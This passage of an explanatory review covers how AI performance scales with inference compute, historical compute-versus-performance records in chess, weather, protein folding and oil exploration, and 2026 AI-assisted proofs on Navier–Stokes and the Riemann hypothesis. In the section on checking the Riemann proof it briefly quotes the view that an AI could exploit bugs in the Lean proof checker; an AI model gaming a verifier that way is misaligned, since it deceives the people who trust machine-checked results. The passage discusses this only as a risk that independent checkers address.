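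Dividing the tokens differently also changes the results. McFadyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the token budget for one long attempt were split among ten shorter ones, counting it as a success if at least one of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts sharing the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
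| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench, the flattest benchmark in the study, gains the most here. A reply counts as a success in this calculation if it scores above the median. The models could evidently give better medical answers than they usually did, and starting a new reply produced those answers when continuing the same one did not. A patient would benefit only if something could pick the best of the ten replies, and the study used the doctors' criteria for that. Brown and colleagues found the same gap between coverage and selection on mathematics problems without an automatic check.

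Dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts works better than using them all on one only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts did better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro the total had to be at least 23 million. The newest models also gained less from making separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

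At very large budgets, fresh starts may regain the advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, and rated each system's solutions against its own solutions at other budgets. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, as in the random-number game that Jones compared with Hex. All four systems kept improving over the whole range, but by the largest budgets they were gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase, so they would have gained more by starting again and keeping the best result.

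All of McFadyen and colleagues' results also come from one simple program around the models. Changing that program nearly quadrupled one model's results in formal proofs, so a better program might well move some of these plateaus. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their figures as a lower bound. They leave several explanations open for HealthBench, including that the benchmark tests knowledge the models either have or lack, and that the language model that scores the answers cannot recognise further improvement.

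### Task length against tokens

A benchmark curve can rise because the model does better on each task, or because a larger budget lets it finish longer tasks. AISI studied the second effect using 78 of its own capture-the-flag exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The two rise together along a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Roughly speaking, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions.

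These round numbers fit the exponent better if it describes how task length grows with tokens, rather than how tokens grow with task length. If tokens grew with task length to the power 0.7 to 1.0, going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task would take 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but going from thousands to millions is a factor of about 1,000. Another AISI result also fits the first reading better. On its cyber tasks, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. That is 7 times the length for 20 times the tokens, an exponent of about 0.65. Depending on which reading is right, a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many tokens.

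Either way, this is a much better return than the logarithmic curves suggest, but the two are compatible. Suppose a benchmark has as many tasks that take one to ten minutes as tasks that take ten to 100 minutes, and so on, and that each task needs tokens in proportion to its length. Every tenfold increase in the token budget then lets the model complete the same number of additional tasks, so the benchmark curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Yet longer tasks don't bring diminishing returns, because a task ten times as long needs only ten times the tokens.

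*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes this distinction in terms of cost. Spending on inference can rise because models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because models use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. AISI's figures suggest that a good part of the rise on cyber and software benchmarks comes from larger tasks. AISI has not tested other fields, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

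A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Questions about images

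Extra reasoning seems to help much less when the difficulty is visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right on every repeated try for only 86% of the groups.

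Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbols. The exam doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. This selection affects the comparison between pictures and text less, since both kinds of question went through the same filter.

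A plausible explanation is that search can't supply information the model has lost. A model first turns the picture into an internal description, then reasons about that description. If the description leaves out the steam above one mug, more reasoning won't recover it. The steam is still in the picture, so a model that can look at the picture again might do better.

*VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and gives them tools for running code and inspecting the images. Models often gave wrong answers even after extensive inspection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Because these are different models, the result doesn't show that Claude would have done as well with fewer tool calls, since it may need more of them than GPT-6.1 Sol does.

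### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) as evidence of this, and in their own HealthBench results, models reached a good answer and then revised it into a worse one.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If the revisions continue for long enough, then

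share of right answers → a / (a + b)

whatever the share at the start. A model that begins with 64% right, corrects 10% of its wrong answers in each round and spoils 8% of its right ones will drift down to 56%. With a verifier that tells it when to stop, b is zero and the share climbs towards 100%. So whether reflection helps depends less on how much of it there is than on whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

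*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using the same inference compute on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model was Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. It answered 64.3% of questions correctly with one chain of reasoning per question. Having it criticise and revise its own answer used more compute and consistently gave lower accuracy. A majority vote over ten separate answers gave 68.7%. The best method, in which several copies of the model answer and further copies combine their answers, reached 71.4% with about 20 times the compute of a single chain.

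The extra compute helped most on hard questions. With 15 to 20 times the original compute, average accuracy across all the methods rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions the model seldom got right. It rose by only 2.2 points on easy questions, which the model already answered correctly 94% of the time.

Current models let users choose how much they reason, and the same problem can arise. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes advice from Anthropic that a model set too high keeps deliberating after the evidence runs out, which "can degrade answer quality". In Saxton's own small test, 18 runs on a programming task and a set of mathematics problems, one model got full marks at low, medium and high effort, and only took longer at the higher settings. Because low effort already earned full marks, higher effort could not improve the score, so the test is weak evidence about harder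 tasks.

### Dividing a reasoning model's gains

The comparisons so far hold the model fixed and vary its inference compute. Reinforcement learning makes reasoning models better than their predecessors and also makes them reason for longer, so comparing the two mixes both effects. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord proposes a way to separate these effects using public data.

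Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, assuming that Anthropic had built 3.7 from 3.5. His method uses a chart of the reasoning model's scores at several lengths of reasoning, with tokens on a logarithmic axis and a straight line through the scores. The older model is a single point a little below the line. Its distance from the line is what reinforcement learning added at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, comes with longer reasoning.

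| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained with longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier put the share from longer reasoning at about half. They measured the training effect by switching off the reasoning model's hidden reasoning, but its visible answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for that difference. Science questions, which depend more on knowing facts, have the lowest share from longer reasoning, though three benchmarks and one pair of models are too few to establish a pattern.

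The larger difficulty is that the two effects aren't independent. Ord measures the training effect at the older model's short length, where it is small. One could equally measure it at the long length, by comparing the newer model with the older one given 30 times as many tokens. If the older model couldn't use the extra tokens at all, training would account for the full 34 points on MATH level 5. The percentages are best read as showing that most of the improvement requires paying for longer reasoning every time.

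Later models fit the same account. In Ord's comparison of OpenAI's models, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. OpenAI's charts imply that matching a gain from more inference compute takes a much larger increase in reinforcement learning compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

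Charts like these show little about how high performance plateaus, which matters more once people are willing to spend heavily on inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Reaching the same performance with a tenth of the total training compute required about 25 times as much inference compute, close to the factor of 15 that Jones measured in Hex. Larger models gained more from each token than smaller ones on long, hard tasks, but less on easy ones.

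### Gains that continue past the training budget

Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains that continue when a model uses more computing per task than it did in training. These gains can come from any learned way of using more computing, such as longer chains of reasoning or larger teams of model copies. Majority voting doesn't count, because people apply it from outside and the model doesn't learn to use it.

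Measuring this requires defining where the training budget ends. Tillman sets the boundary N so that 99% of all the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each, which keeps a few extreme cases from moving it. If a million training tasks each took 10¹⁷ calculations and one took 10²¹, the large task would account for just under 1% of the total, so N would stay at 10¹⁷. This is sensible because the model can't have learned much from one example.

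Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those below it. If f is the curve fitted to results up to N, then at a larger amount of computing C

actual performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase. At 100 times N, it would score 70% if that trend continued. If it scores 62% instead, it has gained 12 of the expected 20 points, so p is 0.6. A model with p = 0 gains nothing from a budget larger than the one it was trained with.

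If the newer models extrapolate, that would explain why McFadyen and colleagues saw them differ from older models on FrontierMath. Extrapolation would also fit a result from AISI's cyber tasks, where the length of task one recent model could complete rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also describes a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not. Summaries of earlier work may be part of the explanation, because they let a model continue a very long task without reading more text at once than it did in training. Tillman expects better handling of long contexts, and better coordination among many copies of a model, to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

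None of these results proves that extrapolation took place, though. Companies may have started to train their models on much longer tasks, which would raise N and produce the same curves. Outsiders can't tell which happened from a rising curve alone, because AI companies don't publish how much compute they used per task in training. If gains stop near N, a company that knows its own training budget also knows roughly how far its model can go. If gains continue past N, the strongest performance may lie at budgets that nobody has tried, and tests for dangerous abilities become much harder to interpret.

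## Historical records of computing power and performance

Tests of language models cover a few years at most, but some older uses of computers have records going back decades, during which the computing power they used grew by factors of thousands or millions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration.

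### Five fields and one regression

For each field, they matched measurements of performance with the computing power behind them and fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain that went with each tenfold increase in computing. The chess record runs from 1957 to 2019 and the Go record from 1990. The weather figures are errors in temperature forecasts by the US agency NOAA. The protein scores come from CASP, a contest held every two years to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The oil figures are success rates for BP's exploratory offshore wells.

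| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained (R²) | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase, estimated from changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 | 93 Elo |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 | 209 Elo |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 | 0.21 °F less error |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 7.5 points |
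| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 22 percentage points |

All five fields show logarithmic returns. In weather forecasting, the reason is that a physical forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours, so doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By that rule, the finer grid alone needed roughly 13,000 times as much computing.

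Thompson and colleagues summarise the third column by saying that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. "Explains" has a narrow statistical meaning here:

R² = 1 − (variance around the fitted line) / (total variance)

The line fits chess better than Go. Chess ratings are typically about 180 points off the line, and Go ratings about 400. R² measures how closely performance follows computing power, not the share of progress that computing power caused. It would be just as high if something else had improved performance at the same steady pace.

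### What the regression cannot separate

Better programs are the obvious candidate. Suppose computing adds b points per tenfold increase, better software adds g points a year, and computing grows by r powers of ten a year. A regression on computing alone then gives

measured slope = b + g / r

In the chess record, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing by 38% a year, so r, the yearly growth in computing measured in powers of ten, is about 0.14. If a tenfold increase in computing were worth only 100 points, growth in computing would account for 14 points a year and software for the other 23.6. The regression estimate would still be 100 + 23.6 / 0.14, or about 269 points per tenfold increase. If computing and software both improved steadily, R² would be 100%.

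Hardware and software also improved together in particular episodes, which makes their effects hard to separate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a 2008 jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings. The association had moved some programs to faster machines at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. In Go, MoGo's developers adopted a new search algorithm and began using supercomputers in the same period.

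Thompson and colleagues tried to remove the shared trend by testing whether larger increases in computing power went with larger gains in performance (last column of the table). The chess estimate falls to 93 Elo, with an R² of only 3% and a margin of error that includes zero. For weather, the relationship is clear only in the three-day forecasts. They point out that the test is severe because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. The chess figure is probably too low, since Hippke's controlled trials with a single engine found much larger gains at all but the largest amounts of computation.

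Thompson and colleagues base their main argument for causation on experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for twice the permitted time and see whether it improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, presumably because they had seen results. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it does not show how much of each slope is due to computing. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this in their conclusion, where the contribution of computing power includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

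The slope relating computing power to forecast error can also include the effect of better data. The average error of NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Over those 45 years NOAA's computing power grew by about eight powers of ten. At 0.33 °F for each tenfold increase, that growth accounts for nearly the whole improvement, leaving almost nothing for the satellites and other instruments that gave forecasters a better picture of the weather at the start of each forecast.

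I trust the oil figure least. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold, and at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would have raised its drilling success rate by more than 200 points. The analysis offsets this impossible gain by estimating that drilling got harder as the easy wells ran out, lowering the success rate by 14 points a year. BP's computing rose so steadily that these two large, opposite effects are hard to separate in the regression. BP is also the only company in the analysis. Thompson and colleagues dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate repeatedly jumped between 0 and 100%.

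### Protein structures

The protein regression has a different weakness. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from CASP and found usable computing figures for only five systems. Two of them, DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, so the slope of 6.7 points reflects gains that depended on data as well as computing.

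Their appendix reports a cleaner measurement, in which Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, used the same software to calculate more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times as much computing improved scores by 6% on the easiest targets, 8% on intermediate ones and 3% on the hardest, where no similar protein has a known structure. The historical regression covers only the hardest targets, so the comparable controlled gain is 3%, less than half the historical one.

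A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a moderate-sized chain might have 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. One way to predict the shape is to simulate the forces between the atoms. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, this proved extremely difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, because the simulations need too much computing and the physical models are not accurate enough. More computing makes the simulations more feasible but does not make the physical models more accurate.

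The other way to predict a protein's shape uses evidence from evolution and from known structures. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. A neural network can learn to turn these clues into a shape by training on proteins whose structures are known.

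AlphaFold 1 learned from 29,427 structures. At CASP in 2018, it predicted 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments with high accuracy, the best result of any group, as *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 points out of 100 on 96 targets. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts its typical error at about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. A hypothetical simulation that scored 60 and gained 3 points with every tenfold increase in computing would need more than a billion times as much computing to reach 88.

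The data behind this took decades to collect. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a paper published soon after AlphaFold 2, reports just over 180,000 experimental structures of some 55,000 different proteins, and almost 220 million known sequences. Determining a structure in the laboratory is slow. Researchers have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good measurements, and any step can fail. Only 35% of human proteins matched an experimental entry when DeepMind applied AlphaFold to them, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

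AlphaFold 2 could not have been trained without solved protein structures, but it also needed a good network design and a lot of training compute. The structures had been accumulating for years before anyone could use them this well.

Computing has since regained some of its importance because trained models can generate more training examples. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains over 260 million predicted structures. ByteDance used distillation to enlarge the training set for *SeedFold* (2025) to 26.5 million samples, and the model outperforms AlphaFold 3 on most protein-related tasks in one benchmark.

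Search at inference time also helps, within limits. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that drawing more samples per target raised the success rate for predicting how antibodies attach to their targets from about 35% to 38%. The model often generated a better structure than the one it ranked first. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a Chinese team took first place in several categories at the 2026 CASP with a system that runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidates. That system also draws on an enlarged set of evolutionary data.

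General-purpose AI agents also need data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) asked leading coding agents to make their own predictions of protein structures. They did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so giving them more attempts would add little. Checking a predicted structure accurately requires laboratory work.

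### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting followed a similar course a few years later, though physical simulation was already working well. A learned forecasting model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. It learns to make these predictions from past weather instead of solving physical equations.

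Most of these models trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) describes it as an hourly record on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. That makes about a million grid points and roughly 750,000 hourly snapshots. Models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast used a subset of the snapshots, from four times of day. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) calls ERA5 important to the success of these models, which by then often forecast most variables slightly better than the best conventional models, using little computing power.

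*Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (2026) notes that atmospheric models use far less computing than leading language models. ECMWF has run a learned model operationally since February 2025 and a 51-member version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, since July 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that it is ten times as fast as the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. These figures cover running it, not training it or producing ERA5.

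How well the learned models perform depends on the measure. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared physical, learned and hybrid models from 11 institutions on 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, a year chosen to avoid the models' training data. For temperature about five and a half kilometres up, learned models based on GraphCast had about the same average error as ECMWF's physical model, the best of the physical ones. ECMWF's learned model had a lower error.

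Part of this advantage may be superficial. Learned models are trained to minimise squared error, which penalises a forecast twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place, once where the storm is and once where the forecast puts it, so a blurred forecast scores better. All the learned models in the comparison lost detail at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. The China Meteorological Administration's model had the lowest error after the seventh day and was also the most blurred. Learned models also underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones and leave out some of the quantities that forecasters need, so they can't yet replace physical models completely. Hybrids, which steer a physical model towards the large-scale pattern of a learned forecast, recover much of the detail.

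Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's two systems on a different task, forecasting wind speed near the ground at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. Without statistical correction, the physical forecasts were substantially better at every range up to 15 days. With correction, most of the gap disappeared beyond the first few days. The physical model's finer grid, 9 kilometres compared with about 30, may account for some of its lead, since local terrain strongly affects wind near the ground.

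Simulation also contributes to the learned forecasts. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) explains that ERA5 blends observations with short forecasts from a physical model, and *WeatherReal* (2024) points out that in daily use a numerical model supplies the learned models' starting conditions. That dependence may not last. In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described a prototype that learned from observations alone and now makes daily forecasts from the latest 30 hours of measurements. In December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

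### Why chess went the other way

There was no sign in NOAA's long, linear trend between computing power and performance that a model using a thousandth of the energy would soon compete with simulation. Such a trend measures what additional computing achieved with the methods of the time, and it can stay steady for decades while the data for a better method accumulate. Steady returns to computing are therefore not enough to show that computing will continue to matter most in a field.

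Millions of human chess games were also available as data, but the strongest programs came to need them less. I think this is mainly because search can find better moves than the ones humans played. An experimentally solved protein structure or a record of yesterday's weather is already the right answer, apart from measurement error, so search can't improve on it.

The simulators also differ in accuracy. Chess self-play follows the rules of the game exactly, but simulations of proteins and weather contain errors that running more simulations doesn't remove.

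Learning also transformed chess, where programs could generate their own training examples. Researchers sometimes do the same for the atmosphere. *ACE* (2023), a learned model for climate prediction, trained on 100 simulated years from a physical model, partly because the historical record offers few samples and only from the recent past. But a model trained this way also learns the simulator's errors. Records of real weather grow only as the weather happens. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a successor to ERA5 that improves the reconstruction of past weather but will still cover only a little more than 75 years.

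## Case reports: large AI runs on open mathematical problems

Unlike the records in weather forecasting and chess, which cover a whole field over decades, the best-known AI results in mathematics from 2026 are single events, each from a different system with a different amount of human help. One advantage they have over benchmarks is that nobody had solved these problems before, so no model could have learned the finished answer from its training data.

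### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each.

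OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, along with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex then spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, while the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August that was significantly more capable than its public model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They ran the new model on all the open Millennium problems (six, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)) and on some other problems, including easier ones.

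Many copies of the model, called agents, worked at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, without any outside force.

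That result persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort, they also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model and had OpenAI's coding tool Codex collect the most useful insights from each group to share with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

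The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes and 300 billion in the whole effort. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though outsiders don't know what the internal model costs to run. At the public price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, over 40,000 times the $150 per problem that Moalla and colleagues allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro on research conjectures.

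Most of that budget went to running many agents rather than running each one longer. Spread over 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens is an average of 13 million each, less than the 50 million that AISI gave a single model for one capture-the-flag exercise. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they were not independent attempts of the kind the coverage formula describes.

The rest of the effort used the other 170 billion tokens, and OpenAI reports no solution to another Millennium problem. The Riemann hypothesis was on that list, so OpenAI's agents tried it in September but did not solve it.

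### Human work behind the proof

People came up with the idea of producing a singularity by applying a force to the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing such flows with rough forces. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, took up their approach with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a force. Their force was smooth, as the Millennium problem requires. OpenAI later realised that the rumour it had heard was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it acknowledges that their result on the forced Euler problem came first.

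Buckmaster objected to OpenAI's account on two grounds. Hardly anyone else was using a smooth force to approach the Millennium problem, and he doubted that a model would choose that route within days from the problem statement alone. He had also put his drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Live Science reports that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

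An ordinary explanation for the choice of route is that OpenAI assigned groups of agents to all four versions of the official problem, two of which ask for a breakdown under a smooth force. Outsiders can't determine whether the drafts made any difference.

Published human work certainly contributed. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng in papers that OpenAI cites. The agents could read such papers while they worked. By Achille and Soatto's theorem, every bit of information that a known strategy shares with the solution can halve the search, so a good strategy may shorten the search more than any affordable amount of computing could. The run therefore shows computing completing a human research programme, but it is weak evidence that computing could have solved the problem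 without one.

The rumour was also informative, because a team that knows current models can solve a problem can spend heavily on it with much less risk of wasting the money. Willison suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might now lead someone to spend millions of dollars trying to publish first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to n never differs from its expected value by much more than √n. When n is a trillion, for example, there are about 38 billion primes, and √n is only a million.

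On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of a four-page note and the source code of a Lean proof, without a paper. The code also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

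*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note, which describes how the two divided the work. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method builds a function that vanishes many times over at every point one wants to count. A function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros, so there can't be many such points. The method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because vanishing many times over is defined using derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

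Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then proposed a way to imitate the repeated vanishing. Its argument links many copies of an operation called a theta lift, and for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested using √X copies. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

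The note's timeline runs 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, and begins with a result that OpenAI had just announced. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had also recently proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. So this proof also drew on earlier research, some of it by other AI systems.

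### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could have read the proof, which ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Yet within about a day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
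2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

The fourth ground matters because Lean is software and can have bugs. Aaronson points out that past bugs in its kernel allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. Two of the checkers in this case address that risk because they have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Aaronson also notes that several AI results without a Lean certificate had to be retracted, but no result with one had.

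Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a further check at the University of Waterloo. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independent kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Reading the proof is far slower. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still derived its main inequality from thirteen unproved hypotheses. Without a machine verifier, the 17 million lines produced by the search would have been unusable for years.

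### The computing behind the Riemann proof

The amount of computing used for the proof is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. The claim in the post's title is a reasonable guess, but no published figure supports it.

The length of the proof gives only a lower bound on the number of tokens used. If a line averages 10 to 20 tokens, writing out 17 million lines once would take 170 to 340 million tokens, less than 0.3% of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. The reasoning and failed attempts could have taken many times more.

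In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a project of similar scale, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working from a known proof. At that pace, writing 17 million lines would take about two weeks, but how much effort went into finding the argument is unknown.

Length also doesn't measure difficulty. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. That version also passed Rubinstein's checks.

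### Answers that are quick to check

Other results from 2026 were short answers that anyone could verify. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable by July 2026, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

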